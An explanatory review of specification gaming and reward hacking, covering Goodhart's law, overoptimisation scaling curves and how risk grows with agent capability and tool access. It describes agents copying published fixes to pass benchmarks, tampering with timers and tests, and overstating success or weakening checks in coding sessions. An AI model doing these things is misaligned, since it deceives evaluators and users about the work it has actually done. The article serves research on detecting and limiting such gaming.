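# How the risk of specification gaming changes as AI agents become more capable

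## What is specification gaming, and what does "more capable" mean here?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the measure used to judge a task but doesn't achieve what people wanted from the task. The usual definition, from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (*Specification gaming*, 2020). They compare it to a student who gets good marks by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing.

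The trouble starts because what people want is usually hard to measure, so they measure something close to it. What they want is the true objective, and the stand-in is the proxy. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives some common pairs: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put this in symbols. For a task x and an output y, they write the true objective as r\*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y), and they call the difference between them the proxy gap:

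Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Gaming is then a shift towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r\*. Nobody observes r\*, so people can't compute Δ directly and can only estimate it with a second check that takes more effort, such as reading the work. Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes the same difficulty.

Researchers use different terms for this behaviour and define them differently. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploits aimed at the measuring mechanism, and "specification gaming" for the broader phenomenon. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or adopting strategies that the task disallows.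 "Specification gaming" is the safest general term, and "reward hacking" fits best where an agent games a reward during training.

### A boat race and a bug fix

The best-known early case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action, observes the result, and receives a number called the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines the agent's policy as the rule that turns all its past actions and observations into probabilities for its next action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, without taking into account why the designers chose that reward.

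In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an example of this in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they used it as the reward. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average, so it would have seemed the better racer to anyone who saw only the score. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently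 or the track had no lagoon, so someone who inspected only the reward rule could have missed the fault.

The second case came a decade later and involves a language model working as an agent. The agent can use tools to run commands, edit files or search the web, and it decides what to do next based on the results, often over hundreds of steps. The harness is the software around the model that supplies these tools and passes information between them and the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records each attempt and collects the grades. The transcript is the complete record of an attempt. The verifier is whatever decides if the attempt passes. It may be a program, another model or a person, and for coding tasks it is usually a suite of tests.

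In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public programming tasks from real software projects. One task asked for code that picks a usable language setting in Ansible, an open-source tool for configuring computers. Ansible's developers had already solved the problem, and the agent's copy of the project still contained the history of later changes, including their solution. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, listed the history of the relevant file, found the change that fixed the problem, displayed it in full and wrote a matching solution. This solution passed the tests and received full marks from the verifier.

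Here the proxy is the test result, and the true objective is to measure whether the model can work out such a fix. Whether copying counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the task. An Ansible user with a broken installation might be happy to get the official fix, however the model found it, but a benchmark score earned by copying doesn't measure the model's ability to work out the fix. The model could also pass without copying. After Luo and colleagues removed the later history, the same model solved the task legitimately in fresh runs. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) found models reading published fixes in the same way on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the revised edition of the first benchmark, engineers repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks because of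 this and other faults.

A pass can also be undeserved without any gaming. Luo and colleagues call any pass that does not reflect the intended work an unearned pass, and they call the share of passes that are unearned the integrity gap. They count a case as a violation only when the transcript shows a concrete mechanism, evidence that the agent knowingly chose it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and a link to the grade. One agent in their sample wrote all seven requested tests, and all seven worked, but it put them in a new file although the grading rubric required an existing one. The verifier passed it anyway, a weakness that calls for a better verifier.

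A good solution can also fail a test. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. An unexpected solution is therefore not proof of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate welcome solutions from unwelcome ones, so someone has to say what the task was meant to achieve.

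### Exploiting a measure and tampering with it

The boat agent found behaviour that the scoring rule overvalued, but it did not interfere with the scoring system. Krakovna and colleagues use the term reward tampering for gaming that interferes with the process that computes the score. They trace it to an assumption that designers seldom state, which is that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification itself. That assumption may hold inside a sealed simulator. But every specification exists physically, as a file on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and an agent that acts in the world may be able to affect it. In their example, users rate a traffic system on its directions. The system could earn high ratings by giving good directions or by nudging users towards destinations that are easy to reach.

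In coding work, tampering means rewriting the tests, altering the logs or interfering with the clock. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites METR's reports of models that manipulated the timer in tasks resembling those of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Wang and colleagues make tampering the last of four levels of gaming. The first level uses surface features that please a grader, such as length or flattery. The second uses shortcuts that imitate sound reasoning, the third exploits a judge's blind spots, and the fourth changes the tests and tools themselves. They expect agents to move through these levels in order as they become more capable, but this is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

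The Ansible case falls between the two kinds. The agent changed nothing in the verifier, and the tests checked the right behaviour, but the environment contained an answer that should have been absent. Dharna and colleagues use this distinction to divide the field into flawed rewards and under-constrained environments, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. The division is still useful for deciding whether to change the scoring rule or restrict what the agent can access.

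Gaming also differs in whether the agent learns it in training or arrives at it during a single task. The boat agent took many rounds of training on one game to learn to circle, while the coding agent copied a fix in a single attempt at its task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models for the second pattern using small grid puzzles presented as text. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, a short route to the goal crosses a hazardous area, and a supervisor is sometimes present. All four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, with no training on the puzzle.

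These figures should be interpreted with care because the prompts withheld the goal, and a model can hardly follow an intention it has to guess. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model the aim of a different puzzle, a miniature boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. This was a large gain, but the new score was still less than half of what another model reached without being told the aim.

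Training can influence how a model behaves even on a task it was not trained on. Developers train current models with reinforcement learning on a great deal of code and mathematics, and if shortcuts earned reward there, training will have strengthened the habit, as Rogero notes. The habit can then appear in ordinary work. Rogero reports a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, in which agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

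### What counts as capability

"More capable" can refer to at least four things, and experiments differ in which of them they change.

Skill is what a model can do as a result of its training. Developers raise it with larger models, more training or better algorithms. Reasoning effort is the amount of computation a model spends on a problem when someone uses it, and operators can raise it without retraining the model. Çağatan and Zhao did so in their miniature boat race, where GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two cells. Its hidden score was 12.66 at medium effort and 21.2 at high effort, compared with 48.42 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed the laps. They regard the two effort settings as comparable, but the numbers could equally reflect a real improvement that left most of the problem in place. The loop was also a poor exploit, since it earned less observed reward than completing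 the laps did (9.43 against 24.07), so some of what looks like gaming here may be the model playing badly.

Tools and access determine what an agent can reach. Leike and colleagues contrast a single robot arm with an agent that has a web browser. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) varied access while keeping the models' skill and the harness fixed. It ran eight models on 300 programming tasks, before and after deleting the project history that contained the published fixes. No model scored higher after the deletion. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. These drops probably understate the copying, because a model that copied a fix it could have written itself would lose no points when the fix was deleted.

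The last component is the length of the task. A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to take a shortcut. If an agent had a 1 percent chance of taking one at each of 10 independent decision points, it would take at least one in about 10 percent of attempts. With 100 such points, it would do so in about 63 percent of attempts, even though it would be no more inclined to take a shortcut at any given point. Long attempts are also harder to check. Mohl and colleagues cite evaluation runs that use between 100 million and a billion tokens (fragments of words) per task, far more than people can read.

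Comparisons between old and new models often vary several of these components at once. In the SWE-Bench Pro data of Luo and colleagues, Anthropic's models ran in one harness and OpenAI's in another, and access to the network and to project histories varied between runs. They therefore treat their rates as describing particular configurations rather than traits of the models. Even if only skill increases, it isn't obvious whether specification gaming would rise or fall. Leike and colleagues expected better-performing agents to produce more surprising behaviour, but noted that they might also behave better because they are more competent at avoiding unsafe states.

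### Why the exploit rate is not the risk

Studies most often report the exploit rate, the share of attempts in which an agent games the measure on a stated set of tasks. This rate combines ability, which is whether the agent can find and carry out an exploit in its situation, with propensity, which is how readily it does so when it can. A rate of zero may mean that the agent declined every opportunity or that it had none. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends that reports state what the agent could inspect, how many independent runs it had, how the evaluators decided that something was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole.

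Risk depends on two further quantities: the harm that a typical case does, and the chance that somebody detects it. With N tasks, a the share of tasks in which the agent is able to game the measure, p its propensity in those tasks, d the chance of detection and h the harm per case, a simple estimate is:

expected undetected harm = N × a × p × (1 − d) × h

The exploit rate is a × p. The invented figures below compare two coding agents, with harm measured in hours of later repair work.

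| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks where it is able to game the tests | 200 | 500 |
| Propensity in those tasks | 50% | 10% |
| Gamed tasks (exploit rate) | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Chance of detection | 90% | 60% |
| Undetected cases | 10 | 20 |
| Harm per case | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Expected undetected harm | 20 hours | 100 hours |

The newer agent takes one opportunity in ten, where its predecessor took one in two, and its exploit rate is half as high. Undetected harm is still five times as large, because reviewers miss four times the proportion of cases and each case does two and a half times as much harm. If detection had stayed at 90 percent, undetected harm would have been 25 hours, slightly more than before. If detection had fallen to 60 percent but harm had stayed at 2 hours per case, it would have been 40 hours.

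The formula omits the work of dealing with detected cases and assumes that serious cases are as easy to catch as trivial ones. An average also hides rare disasters, because fifty cases of 5 hours each have the same total as forty-nine harmless cases and one of 250 hours.

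## Why does optimising a proxy harder eventually hurt?

A proxy can track the true objective well across ordinary behaviour but still mislead anyone who selects the highest-scoring behaviour. Goodhart's law describes this problem. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, warning that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For an AI system, this pressure is optimisation, which includes training for longer, choosing among more candidate answers, and anything else that pushes the score higher. Some proxies remain useful under much more optimisation than others, largely because of how their errors behave at the highest scores.

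### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures by cause. The simplest kind is regressional. If a score is the true value plus noise, selecting high scores also selects noise that happens to be high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so the tallest recruits will be less exceptional in ability than in height.

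Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so a formula that predicts damage from moderate readings will underestimate the damage in the strongest storms.

In causal Goodhart, people change the system by acting on the metric. A planner who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind and make the model wrong. Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. The usual example, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

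Regressional effects require only selection from noisy scores, so even a weak system will show them, while adversarial effects require an agent that can work out how the measure operates and influence it. Greater capability could therefore change the kind of failure as well as its size.

### When a proxy is hackable

Can improving the proxy ever make things worse? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this question into a formal definition. They compare policies by expected return. J₁(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) is its total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies Π, if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

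J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies π and π′ in the set Π, switching from π to π′ raises the return under the proxy (J₁) but lowers the return under the true reward (J₂). If Π contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts.

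That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while policy B always cleans only the attic. Policy B earns more from the proxy than policy A (1 versus 0.5) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions values every policy equally. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two reward functions weight those frequencies differently, some small shift in behaviour will raise one total and lower the other.

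Almost every practical proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, so the definition can't help anyone choose between proxies. It establishes that some change in policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, but not that training will find that change or that it will reduce the true reward by much. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, which starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as J(π\*) < J(π₀), where J is the true return, π\* is the policy that is best for the proxy and π₀ is the base policy. Under this definition, a proxy that wastes effort but leaves people no worse off than before isn't hackable.

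### What selection does to errors

Whether optimisation finds a bad exchange depends on the proxy's errors. Suppose that each possible output has a true value G and a proxy score M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of G. Let G and ξ both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone now picks an output with score m. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the score:

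E[G | M = m] = m/2

More generally, the true value's share of the score is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this rule for normal errors. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 outputs gives an average score of about 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1. Picking the best of 1,000 gives 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and true value widens, but the true value keeps rising, so harder selection still helps.

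This result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never occur. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error falls much more slowly as its size increases. The table keeps G standard normal and compares a normal error with one that follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed curve.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
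|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected true value peaks near a score of 3 and then falls back towards 0, the average of all outputs. A score of 10 could come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, but the true value is a standard normal variable, which exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws. The error exceeds 10 about once in 940 draws. Nearly all outputs that score 10 are therefore of ordinary quality and have very large errors.

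El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove similar results for several distributions. When the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the expected true value rises as optimisation increases, then drops sharply and ends up where it would have been without any optimisation. They suggest that even when the proxy and goal are highly correlated, selecting too small a fraction of candidates can backfire. Their suggested threshold is √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across all candidates. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is about 14 percent.

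When a proxy's errors are independent of the true value, they can cancel all the gains from selection. But they can't make the result worse than average when people accept everything above a threshold, because a higher true value always makes the threshold easier to pass. Optimisation does harm only when large errors go together with low true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst outcomes. As selection tightens, the expected true value falls without limit. Something similar could happen with coding tests, where a program that stores the expected answers can pass every visible test and be useless for anything else.

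Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that if the true value G and the error ξ are both normal and G varies more than ξ, selection keeps helping even when the two are correlated. In their example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when G is small, selection drives the expected true value down to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail thickness alone is not enough to predict the damage.

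*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these results to argue that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or predict the point at which more optimisation starts to hurt. The paper treats the harmful case as a plausible default, because errors can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves out. Economists' multi-task model describes a related effect, in which workers neglect duties that nobody measures.

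Their argument about the breaking point is persuasive, but they base their view of the default on general reasoning about complex goals rather than on measured errors. The existing measurements are more reassuring. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and found scores consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavier-tailed errors.

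### The overoptimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true reward rises and falls as a proxy is optimised. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimise a language model against it. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised for the proxy score and recorded how the gold score changed.

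They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For both, they tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy's probabilities have moved from those of the initial policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

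Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score relative to the initial policy. The coefficient α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the gold score, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the proxy reward model.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At that point the gold score has risen by 1.25. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5, which would require choosing from about 200 billion answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

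Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and cut the gold score to −0.34. But single questions are noisy, and the best of 30,000 had a higher gold score than the sponge. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

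Normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because the gold score would then have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the patterns the model learned from that data no longer hold. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores after extra words have stopped helping.

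### Does a larger model overoptimise more?

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model for both. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimise substantially faster. A repeat with a larger reward model gave similar results. With larger reward models, β shrank and the policy reached higher gold scores. More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons.

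This is evidence against the idea that size alone worsens gaming, but it comes from only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves may stop holding once models can manipulate the proxy.

Later results on model size are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study of direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. In that study, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. The paper also cites experiments in which more capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward, and in some settings this change came suddenly.

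*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested four policy sizes on creative writing. The reward models were language-model judges that compared two stories and chose the better one. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge provided the gold ratings. When a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned in writing before its verdict, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130, though its peak was the highest. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies did better, and the largest peaked at step 450.

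The early peak may mean that larger policies exploit some judges sooner, but Raychev and colleagues don't identify a mechanism. They measured training in steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies by KL divergence. A policy whose KL divergence grows faster per step will peak at an earlier step, even if it overoptimises no more at a given divergence. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

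In their experiments, accuracy on a fixed test was also a poor guide to how well a judge worked in training. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but training with the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, so some of that advantage could reflect shared preferences.

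Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, the data contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks doing harm. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4. Their experiments fitted this curve closely, though log M without the square root fitted almost as well in some of them.

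Developers often limit optimisation by subtracting a penalty from the reward based on the policy's KL divergence from the initial model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early did. Kwa and colleagues show that how well the penalty works depends on how common extreme errors are in the proxy. If the errors are light-tailed, so that extreme ones are very rare, the best policy can reach arbitrarily high true value as the penalty is weakened. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true value than the initial model, because a policy can exploit enormous errors by changing its probabilities only slightly, which incurs little penalty.

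### Pressure is not the same as capability

The theory predicts harm from stronger optimisation pressure on the proxy, which a more capable model does not necessarily apply. It might apply more by searching more thoroughly. It might also find outputs that a weaker model could never produce, such as a convincing forged test log, which would make the error's tail heavier without any extra search. But greater skill can also improve the honest work. In the example with normal errors, adding 2 to the true value of every output makes every choice better by 2 and leaves the gap between score and value unchanged. Gao and colleagues saw something close to this with their larger policy. A model that understands what its users want could also direct its extra skill at that instead of the score. The mathematics does not determine which of these effects will dominate as models gain skill, tools and working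 time.

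## Why might evaluation fall behind as agents gain tools and reach?

An agent with a hundred tools can misuse any of them or combine them badly, so the people who check its work have far more to check than if it had only one. If their checks grow more slowly than the agent's reach, the proxy will cover less and less of what they want. Economists studied a version of this problem long before anyone built such agents.

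### Workers with duties nobody measures

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer whose worker has several duties, only some of which affect any measure of performance. Their leading example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. A footnote describes a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

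In their model, the worker has limited attention and puts it where it pays best. The wage is αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the rate of incentive pay and β is a fixed sum. Raising α gets more of the measured duty done but draws attention away from the rest. If effort moves freely between duties and the unmeasured one is essential, the employer should set α to zero and pay a fixed wage, even when the measured duty is easy to observe. A fixed wage works because people in the model willingly do some work without a bonus. The problem is milder when duties are complements, meaning effort on one makes the other easier.

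AI researchers took up this framework some years ago. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with treating a reward model as an incomplete contract, which doesn't state everything the designer wants. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who used the framework to study underspecified rewards.

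### The same model with an AI agent

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put an AI agent in the worker's place. They start from five axioms:

- The work has N separate qualities, with N at least 2.
- The evaluation captures only K of them, with K smaller than N.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a finite budget of effort, B.
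- With T tools, N is at least T + αT(T−1)/2.

In the last axiom, α is the share of tool pairs that interact (unrelated to the wage rate above). Each tool adds one quality, whether the agent uses it correctly. Each interacting pair adds another, such as whether the agent passes one tool's output properly to the next.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives an example of how an evaluation can miss whether an AI system keeps its promises. A system may promise to read each file individually and then load them all in one batch. Nine human raters who saw only the system's text could not reliably tell whether it had kept the promise, so ratings of the text could not reward keeping it.

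Each quality i has a weight wᵢ, which is its importance to the designer, and the evaluation rewards each measured quality with weight rᵢ. Wang and Huang assume that the agent distributes its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities, with these effective weights:

Measured quality: w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

Unmeasured quality: w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ

λ lies between 0 and 1. The agent follows the evaluation almost entirely when λ is near 1, and has almost fully absorbed the designer's aims when λ is near 0. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

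Their distortion index is the ratio Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ, which is always 1 − λ for unmeasured qualities and higher for measured ones. The first proposition follows from this gap. The agent spreads its effort until one more unit would earn the same weighted gain on every quality, so lowering the relative weight of some qualities moves effort away from them. If every quality gets some effort, each unmeasured quality gets less than the designer would choose, and the same total effort could have produced more valuable work.

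For example, suppose an evaluation measures five of seven equally important qualities. Every w and r is 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer would want 14 percent of the effort to go to each quality, but the agent gives 18 percent to each measured quality and 4.5 percent to each of the other two.

This model describes neglect and assumes that every measured quality is real, so the agent can't forge a test result. A more capable agent, in the sense of a larger B, isn't worse for the designer. In the example, more effort improves every quality, and the percentage of value lost to distortion stays the same.

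Developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality, so Wang and Huang suggest ranking qualities by D before deployment to find the ones most at risk. If raters favour pleasing answers over correct ones, D for user satisfaction will be high and the developer should expect flattery. But Wang and Huang go too far in claiming that a measured quality gets too much effort exactly when its D exceeds 1, because what matters is how its D compares with the others. If three equally important qualities have D values of 2, 1.1 and 0.5, the square-root rule gives them 73, 22 and 5 percent of the effort. The second quality gets less than its ideal third, although its D is above 1.

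### What happens as the tools multiply

Connecting a new tool to an agent takes about the same amount of work each time, but each tool adds more combinations to check than the last. A 101st tool forms 100 new pairs, and if a fifth of pairs interact, evaluators must check 20 new interactions as well as whether the agent uses the tool itself correctly. In their second proposition, Wang and Huang prove that if the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage (K/N) tends towards zero.

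In the table, α is 0.2 and the evaluation measures one quality per tool. The last two columns show the share of achievable value that the agent loses in the square-root example, with λ still at 0.5. In the first of these columns, the reward for each measured quality stays at 1. In the second, the total reward grows with the total number of qualities, so the evaluation puts more and more weight on the few it measures.

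| Tools | Qualities | Coverage | Value lost, constant reward per measured quality | Value lost, total reward grows with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 71% | 3% | 5% |
| 20 | 58 | 34% | 6% | 18% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3% | 46% |

Coverage falls in the same way in both cases, but the resulting loss differs. With a constant reward per quality, the loss rises and then falls, because the agent has few measured qualities to favour once almost everything is unmeasured. Each unmeasured quality gets 32 percent of its ideal effort when the agent has 5 tools and 78 percent when it has 100.

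This shows a gap in the proof. Wang and Huang conclude in their second proposition that an agent with enough tools will show more distortion than any system with a given level of coverage. They cite the first proposition for the claim that distortion grows steadily as coverage falls, but that proposition shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete. Their statement that gaming becomes more severe "structurally and without bound" does not follow from their axioms without a further assumption about how the evaluation's rewards change as the agent gains tools. The growing total reward in the last column is one such assumption, and it seems plausible for an agent trained intensively on a single overall score, however little that score covers.

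*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a version of the distortion index in which higher scores mean worse coverage. To account for T tools, it multiplies the index by log₂(2ᵀ/(T + 1) + 1). A score of 0.1 becomes 0.27 with 5 tools and reaches the maximum of 1 with 14. The library's documentation describes this factor as heuristic, and Wang and Huang's proof does not support such steep growth.

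### Is coverage the right thing to count?

Coverage counts every quality equally. An evaluation that captures 9 percent of the qualities could still capture 90 percent of what matters if most tool combinations are trivial. But one unmeasured quality, such as never deleting a customer's data, may matter more than hundreds of measured ones. The number of qualities also depends on how finely someone divides quality into parts. Wang and Huang acknowledge this and reply that their results need only K, the number of measured qualities, to be smaller than N, the total. That is enough for their first proposition, but the second is about the ratio of K to N.

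Quadratic growth also requires α to stay constant. If each tool interacts with only four others, however many tools there are, N is about 3T, and an evaluation that measures one quality per tool stays at 33 percent coverage. Engineers try to limit interactions in this way when they divide a system into modules.

Someone might also object that a single judge could score the whole attempt, including every interaction. Wang and Huang answer that K would then be 1, because one score is only one dimension of feedback. That answer is mistaken because one score can depend on many qualities. The designer's own objective in their model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent rewarded with that number would neglect none of them. A judge fails when it can't detect some of the qualities, regardless of how many scores it reports.

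Random testing also weakens the cost argument. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model a benchmark organiser and a company that trains its AI to score well. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks can't guarantee good performance on the tasks it leaves out. If the organiser instead draws a task at random from a private pool, the company's best response is to prepare for everything it believes might come up, which may include tasks the organiser doesn't have. By the same logic, evaluators could test a random sample of tool combinations instead of all of them, as long as nobody can predict the sample. The protection declines as companies see more of the tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 revealed per round, the paper's upper limit on the resulting misalignment reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds.

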